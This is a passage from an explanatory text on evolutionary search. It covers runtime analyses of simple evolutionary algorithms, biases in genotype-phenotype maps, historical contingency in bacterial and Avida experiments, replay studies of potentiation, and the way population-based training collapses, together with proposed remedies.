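e n ln n − 1.893n + (e/2) ln n + 0.598

For n = 100 this comes to about 1,070 evaluations, although there are about 10³⁰ possible strings. The last few bits take much of that time. When only one bit is wrong, the child must flip that bit and leave the other 99 alone, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or 0.0037. The average wait for the final bit is therefore 270 evaluations, a quarter of the total.

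*Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) analyses "jump functions", on which the score rises with the number of ones, as before, but drops just before the string is all ones. With 100 bits and a gap of three, a string with 97 ones scores 100, strings with 98 and 99 ones score 2 and 1, and the full string scores 103. The algorithm quickly reaches 97 ones. It then discards any child with 98 or 99 ones, because that child scores lower than its parent, so it can improve only by flipping all three remaining zeros in the same round.

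The chance that three particular bits all flip is (1/100)³, or one in a million. The other 97 must stay as they are, which has a probability of 0.99⁹⁷, or 0.377. One round therefore succeeds with probability 0.000000377, and the average wait is

1 / (0.01³ × 0.99⁹⁷) ≈ 2.65 million evaluations

The usual approximation, e × n³, gives 2.72 million. If each evaluation were a ten-second trial of a real robot, climbing the smooth landscape would take three hours and crossing the gap about ten months. Each additional bit in the gap multiplies the number of evaluations by 99, so a four-bit gap takes about 262 million.

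The score stays at 100 throughout the wait, so the designer sees the same flat line that a finished search would produce. Waiting longer is a weak test of whether the search has finished, because the waiting time varies so much. After 2.65 million evaluations at the edge, there is still a 37 percent chance that the search has not crossed.

Raising the mutation rate so that each bit flips with probability 3/100 cuts the average wait at this gap to about 710,000 rounds, but it also makes single-bit corrections rarer. The best rate depends on the width of the gap, which the designer doesn't know. Doerr and colleagues draw a new mutation rate each round, usually a low one and occasionally a very high one. For a gap of eight, this method was at least 2,000 times faster than the standard rate at every string length they tried, from 20 to 150 bits.

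On a trap function, the slope leads away from the best string, whereas the slope up to a gap at least leads close to it. Suppose a string of ten bits scores 10 if all of them are 1, and otherwise 9 minus the number of 1s. Removing a 1 raises the score almost everywhere, so selection leads to the string of ten zeros, which scores 9 and is as far as possible from the best string. Escape requires all ten bits to flip at once, which takes 10¹⁰ evaluations on average, while trying every string would take only 1,024. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) points out that on some functions the algorithm needs about nⁿ steps, while a complete search needs only 2ⁿ. Restarting from random strings or keeping a varied population can help, but running the same climb for longer is close to hopeless.

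The smooth landscape and the trap are extremes, and in a sense they balance out. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible score function, not counting repeat visits to the same candidate. For example, three candidates that can each score 0 or 1 allow eight possible score tables. Whichever candidate a search tries first scores 1 in four of the eight. In those four tables, each of the other two candidates scores 1 exactly twice, so the first result doesn't help the search choose which to try next.

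The theorem implies that a method beats guessing only on problems whose structure suits the way it searches, so success on one family of problems doesn't guarantee success on another. Mutation with small steps, for example, relies on good candidates having good neighbours. The theorem is sometimes misread as showing that evolutionary search is no better than guessing. Its average gives equal weight to every table of scores, and almost all of these tables are patternless lists that nobody could write down, whereas a designer's score is a short program and similar robots usually get similar scores.

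Selection can take too long to reach the peak even when a landscape has only one peak and no gaps. In *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved that the algorithm maximizes every linear score in time of order n ln n, but takes exponential time on some single-peaked functions. One way to build such a landscape is to wind a narrow ridge through the space of strings, so that the path to the peak is extremely long and every shortcut requires many simultaneous flips.

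In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), Artem Kaznatcheev showed that on some single-peaked fitness landscapes, a population that moves from each genotype to a fitter neighbour can need exponentially many steps to reach the peak. On some rugged landscapes, assuming a widely believed conjecture in computer science, no evolutionary process can find even a local optimum in a reasonable time, so a population would keep improving ever more slowly. Biologists had mostly assumed that populations reach a local optimum fairly quickly, and had argued about whether it was the best one.

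These results concern worst-case landscapes, and Kaznatcheev leaves open how many natural landscapes are like that. They still matter for interpreting a training run, because a score that has been rising slowly for a very long time may still be far from a peak. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) applies similar reasoning to theories in which evolution equips the mind with quick methods suited to its problems. Some of these theories explain quick thinking only by relying on evolution to find the right methods, which no algorithm can do reliably with reasonable resources.

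### Some variants arrive far more often than others

In all these runtime results, every bit is equally likely to flip. But selection acts on the phenotypes that the bits produce, and these are rarely equally likely even when the genotypes are. *Developmental Constraints and Evolution*, a 1985 paper by John Maynard Smith and eight colleagues, gave biologists the standard vocabulary for this. It defines a developmental constraint as a limit or bias in the phenotypes that can arise, caused by the way the organism develops. Such biases are difficult to measure in real embryos, so much of the quantitative work uses molecules and computer models.

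Researchers often study RNA because a program can predict from a strand's sequence which letters will pair up when it folds. The sequence is the genotype and the folded shape is the phenotype. *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) examined strands of 20 letters, which have about 1.1 trillion possible sequences but only 11,219 shapes. Most of the sequences fold into a few of those shapes. Schaper and Louis then simulated a population of 100 strands that all had one common shape, and recorded how long mutation took to produce each of the others. The most common appeared after about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, 42 percent of the shapes that a single mutation could produce had never appeared. They estimated that finding all of them would take more than 10¹³ generations.

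When many mutants arise in each generation, the median time until a shape p first appears is

T = ln 2 / (N L μ φ)

N is the population size, L is the length of the strand, μ is the mutation rate per letter, and φ is the fraction of mutations from the current shape that produce p. When mutants are rarer, the constants change, but T stays inversely proportional to φ. The fitness of p doesn't appear in the formula because selection can't act on a shape before a mutation produces it.

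Schaper and Louis tested whether this can change which shape takes over a population, using strands of 12 letters. A population of 1,000 started with one shape, and two other shapes were fitter. Mutation produced the first of these with φ = 0.067 and the second with φ = 0.0015, about 45 times less often. The first had a fitness advantage of 0.2 percent, and they gave the second an equal or larger one. The first was much more likely to take over, even when the second was much fitter.

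A rough calculation helps explain this. A new mutation's chance of becoming established is proportional to its advantage, so the second shape would need an advantage about 45 times as large to make up for arriving 45 times less often. In the simulations, it needed an even larger advantage when mutations were rare, because the common shape tended to arise several times in quick succession. No single mutation led from one shape to the other, so a population that had settled on the common shape faced the kind of gap that takes millions of evaluations to cross. A ratio of 45 is also small compared with those among strands of 100 letters, where the frequencies of shapes differ by more than 50 orders of magnitude, according to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*.

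The frequent forms also have something in common, which is that they tend to be simple. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain this with the old story of monkeys at typewriters. A monkey that types text directly needs 1,000 correct keystrokes to produce 0101… to a length of 1,000 digits. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, 21 correct keystrokes are enough, because a program of that length can say "print 01 500 times". A patternless string has no such short recipe. The probability P(p) of getting an output p from random input therefore has a ceiling that falls exponentially with its complexity:

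P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

K(p) estimates the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b are constants for the system. A symmetric shape has a short description because its parts repeat.

Johnston and colleagues tested this on polyominoes, flat shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles. The genome specifies which tile edges stick together. The selection rule gave the top score to any shape made of 16 squares, of which there are 13,079,255. Only 17 of these shapes belong to the two most symmetric classes, yet they made up about 30 percent of the winners. Selection explains why the winners had 16 squares but not why so many were symmetric, since lopsided shapes scored just as well. Sampling 100 million random genomes without selection predicted well which 16-square shapes would win most often.

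Natural molecules fit the same pattern, though less decisively. Symmetric arrangements are far more common among 34,287 known protein complexes than the range of possible arrangements would suggest. For natural RNA strands of 30 letters, the frequency of each shape correlates at 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. Selection in nature may also have favoured simple shapes for their simplicity. Only the simulation rules that out, because every winner in it scored the same. The bias itself is widespread. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (2026) found unequal frequencies in models of RNA, proteins and polyominoes.

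### The encoding of a network or program

An artificial neuron small enough to check by hand has the same bias. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible lists of parameter values. Sixteen rules could link two such inputs to one output. Twelve lists produce the rule "always off" and 4 produce "always on". Eleven other rules come from one list each, and the remaining three come from none.

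A random list therefore ignores its inputs 59 percent of the time. Before Salimans and colleagues changed the design of their Atari networks, some of the networks always pressed the same button, which is a similar problem on a larger scale. One of the three missing rules, "on unless both inputs are on", becomes possible if b can also be 1.5. The other two are "on if exactly one input is on" and its opposite. No parameter values produce either rule, so a designer would never find a correct neuron, however many they scored. Adding a second layer of neurons makes both rules possible.

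Random parameters tend to produce simple behaviour in large networks too. Johnston and colleagues cite experiments in which the simple functions that random sampling produced most often appeared with similar probability after training by gradient descent. The bias therefore seems to persist under a quite different search method, which makes it more plausible that it also affects evolved networks.

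For programs, the choice of language has the same effect. If the language has a "repeat" command, one short instruction can produce a regular gait, and a single mutation can change every stride. Without that command, each stride needs its own instructions, so a regular gait rarely arises. Designers can use this deliberately. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, evolved grids of 0s and 1s towards a target and found that the search was faster when mutations were more likely to produce simpler results. The no-free-lunch theorem limits this advantage, since a bias that speeds up the search for regular targets must slow the search for some irregular ones.

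The polyomino experiment also suggests a check on repeated results that takes little compute. If twenty runs all end with hopping robots, the designer can generate many random lists without selection and count how many of the robots that move do so by hopping. If most of them hop, the encoding probably explains much of the agreement between the runs. If hardly any do, selection is the better explanation. A gait that never appears in the sample may be impossible or merely rare, and a larger sample can settle which only if the gait appears in it.

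## Would the same selection rule give the same result twice?

Random sampling shows what an encoding tends to produce, but not how much one run's result depends on its history. To find that out, the designer has to run the rule again with new seeds, either from the beginning or from a point saved partway through. Biologists have run similar experiments on bacteria for about thirty years.

### Gould and Conway Morris

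*Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes Gould's prediction that any replay of life's tape would lead evolution "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". Gould also thought nobody could do the experiment.

Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion. Kaçar and Gaucher (2012), in *Towards the Recapitulation of Ancient History in the Laboratory*, summarise his position as many pathways to relatively few destinations. His main evidence is convergence, where lineages independently evolve similar solutions. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, he points to the flagellum, a rotating tail used for swimming, which evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Microbes in both groups also adapted independently to extreme heat and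 to very salty water. On this view, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, history alters only minor details.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same result. Blount and colleagues find that repeatable outcomes are common when the outcome is broadly defined. Twenty runs may well all produce a robot that moves forward on its feet, though probably no two will produce the same twelve numbers. A list of convergences can't show how often convergence happens, because it leaves out the lineages that faced the same problem and evolved differently.

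Lineages can also end up alike for reasons other than selection, as may have happened with the twenty hopping robots. *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (Bundy, Ofria and Lenski, 2021) describes the philosopher Russell Powell's distinction between parallelism, where lineages end up alike because they inherited the same developmental machinery, and convergence, where outside selection makes them alike.

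### Adaptation, chance and history

In 1995 Travisano and colleagues found a way to measure how much each factor contributes. As Bundy and colleagues describe it, the experiment began with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had evolved separately from one ancestor for 2,000 generations, feeding on the sugar glucose. The team took three clones from each population and let all 36 evolve for another 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. They then divided the outcome into three parts:

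- Adaptation is the change in the average across all the populations.
- Chance is the variation among populations with the same ancestor, since these started alike and lived under the same conditions.
- History is the variation among groups with different ancestors.

An invented example with three ancestors, each founding two populations, shows how to separate the parts. Only the first of its two traits affects the score. For simplicity, both traits start from the same values.

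| Ancestor | Starting value of both traits | Final value, trait that affects the score | Final value, trait that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10.1 and 9.9 | 1.8 and 2.4 |
| B | 5 | 10.2 and 10.0 | 5.1 and 4.7 |
| C | 8 | 9.8 and 10.0 | 7.9 and 8.3 |

The first trait's average rises from 5 to 10 through adaptation, and the final values no longer show which ancestor each population came from. The second trait's average barely changes. Its final values stay close to those of the ancestors, so history accounts for most of the variation and chance for a little.

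Travisano and colleagues found that a thousand generations on maltose largely erased the differences in fitness that had built up on glucose, while chance and history mattered more for cell size, which was not under direct selection. Experiments on yeast, cyanobacteria and several other microbes have since shown the same general pattern.

Starting differences fade faster in traits that affect the score, because populations that start behind have more improvements available and gain more. In the example, A's descendants gain 8 units and C's gain about 2. Nothing pulls a trait that doesn't affect the score towards a common value, so each population keeps what it inherited and drifts a little. Populations also catch up only if they can all reach the same peak. If they start below different peaks, selection may move each one to the top of its own and preserve the difference.

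This makes the score the worst measure of whether two runs agree. The website of the LTEE, the long-term experiment that supplied the twelve populations, reports that their fitness trajectories are very similar but not identical. It adds that this is perhaps unsurprising because fitness combines the effects of the underlying changes. Similarly, two robots can cover the same distance with different gaits.

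Chance and history in this sense correspond roughly to Beatty's two meanings of contingency, unpredictability and causal dependence, as Bundy and colleagues point out.

### One population in twelve

Richard Lenski started the long-term experiment in 1988 with twelve initially identical populations of *E. coli*. The flasks held a small amount of glucose for food and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* can't use as a carbon source when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, cells in one population began to use the citrate. A later mutation improved this weak ability, and the population grew several times larger.

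Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for the long wait. The final mutation might be extremely rare, in which case the ancestor would have been as likely to produce it as any later cell. Or it might be an ordinary mutation that worked, or could occur, only after certain earlier ones. Lenski's group had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so they could thaw cells from different dates and let them evolve again.

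No cells that could use citrate appeared among more than eight trillion ancestral cells, or among about nine trillion cells from clones of the first 15,000 generations. Clones from later generations produced them significantly more often. A change by about generation 20,000 had therefore made citrate use more likely to evolve, but did not itself enable it. Biologists call this potentiation, and also use the word for the probability of reaching an outcome from a given state.

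*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after thirty years only one of the twelve populations had evolved citrate use, and that not all the events behind it were known. The paper's explanation is that a lineage had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition subsided.

Other biologists dispute how much the population's history mattered. Minnich, Hovde and their colleagues suspected that the delay came from the conditions of Lenski's experiment (*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, 2025). When they selected directly for growth on citrate, they got citrate users in far fewer generations. Blount and colleagues' result still stands, because under Lenski's conditions the later clones were more likely than the early ones to evolve citrate use. But the faster result shows that potentiation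 depends on the selection rule as well as on the population. Changing the rule can make a nearly unreachable outcome routine, so a designer who wants a particular ability may do better to score it directly than to wait for a lucky history.

Twelve populations are also a small sample, so one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 38 percent over the same period. If Lenski had kept a single flask, he would probably have concluded that *E. coli* doesn't evolve citrate use under these conditions.

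The freezer holds nothing older than 1988. To go further back, Kaçar and Gaucher replaced a gene essential for making proteins in modern *E. coli* with a reconstruction of its ancestor from about 500 million years ago. The engineered bacteria took roughly twice as long to divide, so they had room to improve under selection. If the old gene repeatedly evolved towards the modern version, that would support Conway Morris's view, and if it settled on other solutions, that would support Gould's. The 2012 paper proposes this test but doesn't report its results.

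### How long does history last?

Travisano and colleagues suspected that a much longer first phase might have effects that selection could not erase. Bundy and colleagues tested this on digital organisms in Avida, a system where programs that perform certain logic functions on their inputs run faster and so leave more copies.

Ten populations evolved from one ancestor in an environment that rewarded 38 functions. The experimenters took the most common program from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates. An update is Avida's unit of time, and 500,000 updates were about 66,000 generations on average. Each of these 30 programs founded ten populations in each of two new environments, and the resulting 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates. The "overlapping" environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones. The "orthogonal" environment rewarded only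 the new ones.

In the overlapping environment, adaptation contributed several times as much to fitness as history did when the founders had a short past. For the founders with the longest past, history contributed as much as adaptation or slightly more. In the orthogonal environment, adaptation contributed more than history within a few thousand updates, even for the founders with the longest past. In all ten original lineages, a long past affected adaptation more strongly in the overlapping environment than in the orthogonal one.

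Bundy and colleagues say that deep history constrained adaptation in the overlapping environment, but "constrained" may be too strong, because adaptation here means improvement during the second phase, and programs that already performed many of the old functions had less left to gain. The more useful finding is that the differences between lineages persisted. The old functions still earned rewards, so a lineage that had learned more of them kept its lead. In the orthogonal environment those functions were no longer rewarded, which put all lineages back near the start.

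*Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, an earlier Avida study by Wagenaar and Adami, also found that history matters more when the old and new environments are similar. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, by Smith, Smith and colleagues, found that both recent and distant history affected fitness in bacteria, but only recent history did so predictably. Differences between runs are therefore likely to persist when a designer adds new tasks to an existing score, perhaps more than after a complete change of task.

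The starting point can matter even more than what follows. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested every possible Avida program of eight instructions, about 209 billion of them, and found 914 that could copy themselves, which no shorter program can do. The 914 fall into two types with different copying routines, and no single mutation turns one type into the other. The researchers then evolved ten separate populations from each program. Almost all the programs became fitter, but in runs of that length only programs of one type evolved any of the nine rewarded logic functions. A designer who happened to start with the other type would have seen fitness rise and could have wrongly concluded that the rule worked.

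The early score was a good guide in this case, since the fittest of the 914 programs belonged to the type that could evolve further. The researchers also ran 200 repeats with all 914 in one population, and the eventual winners descended from programs in a small region of the possibilities. Much of the contingency in the separate runs therefore came from starting each one with a single ancestor.

### Replaying a search

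Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, adapt these biological methods for people who use evolution to solve problems. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an outcome, such as solving the task, and a past run that reached it.
2. Record the population at various points in that run. A program can repeat the original run exactly from its seed, so nobody needs to store the data until they know which run is interesting.
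3. Restart evolution many times from each saved point, with a new seed each time and everything else unchanged.
4. Measure how each restart ends. The share of restarts that succeed estimates the potentiation at that point.
5. Look for points where this share changes sharply, and then for the events responsible.

A restart from generation 50 of a 200-generation run should last 150 generations, so that every population gets 200 in total. Saving the whole population is also better than saving only its best member, because success can depend on the mixture of candidates.

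To demonstrate the procedure, Ferguson and Lalejini chose a small programming task in which a program must report whether a whole number is below 1,000, above 2,000 or neither. Each run evolved 500 programs for 200 generations, and a program's score was the percentage of 100 training cases it got right. A solution also had to pass 1,000 test cases that selection never used. They deliberately made success rare by leaving the system untuned and the runs short.

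Of 1,000 runs, 3 solved the task and 529 stopped at a best score of exactly 75 percent, a local optimum. Researchers then replayed the three successful runs, called Populations A, B and C, 100 times from each generation before the solution appeared.

In Population A, the best score rose from 48 to 75 percent at generation 28, but the chance of eventual success did not change substantially. At generation 39, that chance rose from 1 to 40 percent while the best score stayed at 75 percent. By generation 57, nearly every replay succeeded, although the original run didn't find its solution until generation 75.

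In Population B, the chance of success and the best score moved together. The chance of success stayed between 0 and 13 percent for a long time, then rose from 5 to 62 percent at generation 93, just as the best score rose from 75 to 76. The solution appeared at generation 120.

Population C escaped the local optimum at 75 percent, but its chance of success fell substantially along the way, and it got stuck again at 99 percent. An event in generation 170 then both raised that chance and produced the solution. Some of the fall may be due to the deadline, since every replay ends at generation 200 and a population that stands still has fewer generations left in which to succeed.

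With 100 replays per generation, an estimate near 40 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so the jump in Population A can't be noise, though some of the early ups and downs in Population B could be.

### What a best score leaves out

At generation 39, Population A's best score had been 75 percent for eleven generations, the same score at which the 529 runs finished. A designer watching the usual graph would have seen a stalled search and might have stopped it. In Population C, the search could also get stuck at 99 percent.

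Part of the explanation is that the best score reflects very little of what selection responds to. Ferguson and Lalejini's runs used lexicase selection, which chooses each parent by going through the test cases one at a time in random order and keeping only the programs that do best on each. A program that fails most cases but handles an unusual one can become a parent, but the best total score doesn't reflect its presence. A better summary of the population might reveal some potentiation that the best score misses.

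The event in Population A is still unexplained. No mutation occurred at that moment in the line of descent that came to dominate, but selection can change a population's potential without a mutation. Perhaps a promising program that existed in one or two copies left enough offspring to make it unlikely to die out by chance.

A potentiating event sometimes lowers the score. In an earlier Avida experiment that Ferguson and Lalejini describe, one harmful mutation raised a population's chance of evolving associative learning (the ability to link a cue with a response) by 64 percentage points. The mutation that produced the ability came 26 steps later in the lineage. A rule that judged each mutant strictly by its immediate score would have rejected the earlier, harmful mutation.

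Similarly, at generation 500 of one of Lenski's bacterial populations, a lineage that later died out was fitter than the lineage that eventually won. Researchers took two clones from each lineage, founded ten new populations from each clone, and let them evolve for 883 generations. The winning lineage's descendants ended up fitter on average, so its success was more than luck.

Researchers picked all of these lineages because they eventually succeeded, which affects what the graphs can show. If a run starts with a 0.3 percent chance of success, the chances from all the states it might reach by generation 39 must also average 0.3 percent. Population A's rise to 40 percent must therefore be balanced by falls in other runs, and at most about 7 or 8 runs in 1,000 can be expected to have a chance that high at that generation. Every successful run must climb from 0.3 percent to 100, but the climb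 could be gradual, so the sudden jumps are informative. Ferguson (2024) found single mutations that turned associative learning from a rare possibility into a near certainty in every lineage he studied.

With a success rate of 0.3 percent, one run reveals little about a selection rule. A designer who ran this system once would almost certainly see it fail. Even a set of 100 runs would include no successes 74 percent of the time, and it takes about 1,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. But if the first run happened to be Population A, the designer might publish the rule as a method that solves the task in 75 generations.

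### Limits of the method

Explaining three successes with replays took roughly 36,700 additional runs, which is feasible for a toy problem but not for a large neural network. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest starting with widely spaced points and then looking more closely wherever the chance of success changes. For a run of 1,000 generations, this could mean testing ten evenly spaced points, then ten within the interval where the chance changes most, then ten within that. At 100 restarts per point, this would take 3,000 restarts, compared with 100,000 for testing every generation. But the wide spacing would miss a rise and fall in the chance of success between two neighboring points.

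A sharp change also shows when something happened but not what it was. In Population B, two mutations occurred in the dominant line at the crucial generation. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to build one population with only the first mutation and another with only the second, then replay both. Ferguson and Lalejini call these "engineered" replays because neither population existed in the original run.

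The method can't guide a search while it is running, because estimating the chance of success from the present state takes longer than finishing the run. It is also of little use when every run succeeds, since the outcome then doesn't depend on a rare history. If every run fails, all the estimates are zero. Replaying the highest-scoring failed runs instead may not help, because a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a run was close to success.

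As far as Ferguson and Lalejini know, all replay studies so far have used populations that reproduce asexually, and have looked for mutations as the cause. No one yet knows whether findings from one population apply to another, or to a different evolutionary system. It is also unknown whether changing a system to make past potentiating events more common would make new runs succeed more often.

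## Why can copying the current best lead to a worse final result?

In Ferguson and Lalejini's replays, a population's best score was a poor predictor of its chance of eventual success. Population-based training overwrites the networks with the lowest current scores, up to a thousand times in a long training run. Some of those networks might have achieved the best final scores if they had been kept.

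### How a population collapses

The learning rate shows the problem most clearly, and a network with a single parameter x is enough to explain it. Suppose the error is x²/2 and every measured slope carries random noise with a variance of 1. A training step with learning rate η moves x towards zero by the fraction η, and also shifts it at random by η times the noise. After many steps x jitters around zero, with an average error of

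η / (2(2 − η))

Cutting the rate η from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the error about sixfold, from 0.167 to 0.026, and most of the reduction happens within twenty steps. However, x then moves more slowly, taking six or seven steps instead of one to cover half the distance to a new optimum. In a real network, which has many local optima, small steps also make training less likely to leave the one it is in.

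PBT compares networks after the benefit of a low learning rate has appeared but before the harm has. When a network with a low rate wins, the program copies it and raises or lowers the copy's rate, and the lower rate tends to win again. Doulazmi and colleagues call this hyperparameter collapse. If the winning rate is multiplied by 0.8 each round, it falls to about a tenth of its starting value after ten rounds. In a run of a billion steps with a comparison every million, ten rounds take 1 percent of the training.

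Copying also reduces variety among the networks, regardless of how the hyperparameters change. Lineages die out until all the networks are closely related and near the same local optimum, which Doulazmi and colleagues call diversity collapse. For their simulated humanoid, one such optimum is running on one leg. Almost any change to this gait lowers the robot's score a lot, so a population that has settled on it tends to stay there.

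### What it cost in five tasks

Doulazmi and colleagues measured the harm from this copying by comparing PBT with random search on five tasks in Brax, a physics simulator for training robots. Both methods used 32 agents. PBT compared its agents every million steps and tuned the learning rate and a setting that encourages varied actions. The agents in random search kept their random initial settings and never copied one another, so the difference in the two methods' scores is the effect of selection. The scores below are for the best agent in each population, given as interquartile means over seven seeds, which leave out the highest and lowest quarter of the results.

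| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Multiple-Frequencies PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion | Multiple-Frequencies PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
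| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, PBT was well ahead of random search at 50 million steps, the usual length for most of these tasks, so a designer who stopped there would have picked PBT. Over the next 950 million steps, PBT gained only 48 points, while random search more than doubled its score. A single agent with the default settings reached 4,261, which was higher than the best of PBT's 32 agents.

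Hopper is the exception, since PBT stayed level with random search there. Neither improved much after the first 50 million steps, so PBT's greedy selection could do less harm. Some improvement was still possible, though, since Multiple-Frequencies PBT reached 2,819.

These scores mix two effects of copying, because a copy inherits both weights and hyperparameters. A reinforcement-learning agent sometimes finds a good way of moving by luck, and copying its weights spreads that behavior through the population. To separate this effect from that of tuning, Doulazmi and colleagues gave every agent the same default hyperparameters for the whole run and copied only weights between agents. They compared this population with 32 agents trained independently with the same hyperparameters.

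On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, agents that copied weights under PBT with fixed hyperparameters scored higher than agents trained independently, so spreading lucky finds can help. PBT's scores on those two tasks dropped when it could also tune the hyperparameters, which points to hyperparameter collapse. On other tasks, PBT sometimes scored lower than the independent agents even with fixed hyperparameters. Hyperparameters could not have collapsed in those runs, so the likely cause is the loss of variety among the agents.

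Doulazmi and colleagues conclude that an appreciable share of the gains from population methods comes from lucky exploration. This also makes the original PBT results for games harder to interpret. PBT outperformed random search there, but random search copies no weights, so the gap doesn't show how much the hyperparameter tuning contributed.

### Giving slow starters more time

The simplest remedy is to compare the agents less often. Doulazmi and colleagues ran ordinary PBT with intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, and most of the versions with longer intervals beat random search. But the best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah, and nobody knows in advance which interval is right for a new task. Long intervals also leave poor agents training for longer.

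Multiple-Frequencies PBT therefore uses all four intervals at once, with eight agents in each group. When a group compares its agents, better ones from other groups can replace those in its third quarter. If an agent from a slower group is ahead, the faster group copies both the agent's weights and its hyperparameters, since the faster group has probably been greedy. If an agent from a faster group is ahead, the slower group copies the weights but keeps its own hyperparameters, so a collapsed learning rate can't spread to it. Results were worse when hyperparameters could pass in both directions, and also when nothing could move between groups.

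Adding agents is a less reliable remedy. On Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 agents than with 32, perhaps because a larger population finds a strong local optimum sooner and then fills up with copies of it. Using a statistical model to choose the new settings, as the variant PB2 does, doesn't solve the problem either. PB2 also fell behind random search in the long runs. According to *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025), this may be because the theory behind such variants guarantees only that their results will approach those of the greedy schedule, although earlier papers had claimed they would approach those of the optimal one.

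Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, had already tried to predict which networks would do well later. Their method, FIRE PBT, divides the networks into groups, one of which runs ordinary greedy PBT. To set the fitness of a network in the next group, a spare worker copies its weights, trains the copy with the greedy group's settings and records how fast its score rises. If two copies both reach 60 percent accuracy, and 1,000 steps later one is at 64 percent and the other at 67, the network behind the second copy gets the higher fitness. If a copy improves clearly faster than the greedy network it is tested against, the greedy network takes the copy's weights. The eventual winner has then trained at the next group's high learning rate before the greedy group's low one.

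FIRE PBT assumes that of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will finish higher. Doulazmi and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but the method worked well for an image classifier on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs. Dalibard and Jaderberg ran PBT and FIRE PBT five times each with 50 workers, then trained new networks on the learning-rate schedules each method had found. PBT's schedules lowered the rate almost from the start and gave an average test accuracy of 71.7 percent. FIRE PBT's schedules gave 76.5 percent. A schedule that experts had tuned by hand, which raises the rate for the first five passes through the data and keeps it high until the thirtieth, gave 76.6 percent.

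*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2026) changes the interval during the run instead. The interval starts at 1 percent of the training budget. When progress stalls or becomes too slow, the program restarts the population and doubles the interval. Half the networks restart from random weights. The others inherit good weights multiplied by 0.2, with some noise added, which keeps part of what they learned but may move them away from the old optimum.

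Chebykin and colleagues tested Iterated PBT on four image-classification tasks and four Brax tasks, with eight networks per population and eight repeats. Averaged over the tasks, it did much better than five earlier PBT variants with untuned intervals. It was still significantly better than four of the five when each used its best interval for each task, which took four times as much computation to find. The fifth, BG-PBT, had a higher average than Iterated PBT, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.50). Iterated PBT did substantially worse when the researchers kept its interval constant.

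They also replayed the schedules on fresh networks, as Dalibard and Jaderberg had done. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, a single new network reached 73.4 percent accuracy, compared with 73.0 in the original runs. On Humanoid, replaying the schedules gave a score of 6,939, compared with 9,272 originally. Most of the benefit in image classification seems to come from the schedule, whereas much of the original Humanoid score depended on the program being able to copy lucky agents from a population.

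It is unclear which remedy would work best on larger systems. FIRE PBT did worst of the variants in the eight-network comparison, probably because its groups were too small, and Multiple-Frequencies PBT wasn't included because it needs a larger population. Chebykin and colleagues haven't tested Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and expect some rival methods to do better on larger budgets. None of these experiments trained a language model. Training a population also multiplies the compute needed by the population's size, and one ImageNet experiment with 50 workers took about 200 TPU-core-days (a TPU is a chip built for training networks).

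### When the score leads away from the goal

Allowing more time between comparisons helps only if the candidate that would end up better scores higher by the next comparison. On a deceptive score, the route to the best result passes through candidates that score badly, so waiting longer isn't enough. The trap function is an extreme case because its slope leads away from the best string.

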